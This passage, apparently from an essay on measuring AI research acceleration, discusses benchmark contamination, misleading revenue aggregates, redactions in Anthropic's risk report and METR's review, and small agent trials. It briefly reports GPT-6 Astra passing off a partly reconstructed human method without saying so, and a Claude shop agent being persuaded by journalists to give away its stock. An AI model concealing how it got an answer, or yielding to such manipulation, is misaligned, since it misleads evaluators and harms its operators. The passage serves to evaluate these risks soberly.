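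Fresh questions are a partial defence, and unpublished papers supply them steadily, but each question works only once. While Epoch AI was finishing its report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding that method without saying so. Its score showed that it knew the answer, but revealed little about whether it could invent one.

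Another defence is to use quantities that companies already want to increase for other reasons. Lifland and colleagues have started to use revenue, which a company cannot raise by training a model for a test. But revenue can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total could increase the combined growth rate even if neither company's growth sped up.

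Two invented companies show the effect. One starts with $10 billion in revenue and triples it every year, and the other starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year.

| | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | |
| Year 1 | $30 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | 3.6-fold |
| Year 2 | $90 billion | $100 billion | $190 billion | 4.8-fold |
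| Year 3 | $270 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,270 billion | 6.7-fold |

The total's growth rate rises every year, although neither company's does. Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic could keep growing at the same pace once it made up most of the total.

Measuring code output has a similar weakness. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output, one participant said that cheaper code let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. Using several measures with different weaknesses is safer than relying on one, because a company would find it hard to distort all of them in the same direction.

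### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic's redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) matter more than usual because the public evidence alone could support a different conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

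An earlier case shows how a company's public summary of its own confidential findings can understate uncertainty. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

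The public learned this because an outsider had seen both versions and had the right to say when redactions affected its findings. That is a good reply to people who dismiss any study with redacted pages, but it works only for readers who trust METR. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence could be read in several ways. One remedy would be to let reviewers from both camps see the same documents under the same secrecy rules. If a reviewer who expects bottlenecks and one who expects an explosion both reported a doubling, outsiders would have much better grounds to believe it.

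### Small tests and what they can prove

Long, messy tests are expensive, so researchers run very few of them, and the results are hard to compare. People can therefore pick whichever result suits their view. Kapoor and colleagues describe a Claude model that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Even after improvements had made the shop profitable, Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded the model to give everything away. In another test, Claude agents built a compiler (software that turns code into a working program) that could handle the core of the Linux operating system.

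Two rejected papers are also weak evidence about how often AI would fail. If agents produced an acceptable paper one time in five, two attempts would both fail 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). It would take 14 rejections in a row to make a success rate that high look unlikely by the usual 5% standard. A company that could afford a hundred attempts might get a lot of good research from agents that usually fail, if its staff could pick out the good papers.

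The researchers reply that they learn more from an agent's logs than from a pass or a fail. Two rejections are too few to estimate the failure rate well, but if an agent gets dozens of bad reviews and only adds caveats, that is a specific weakness they can check for in the next model. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers state in advance how much human help they will allow, publish the logs and analyse what the agent did. The July researchers also plan to test newer models on more papers. If they keep the budget, time limit and grading the same, the results will be much easier to compare, and both camps will have a chance to predict them.
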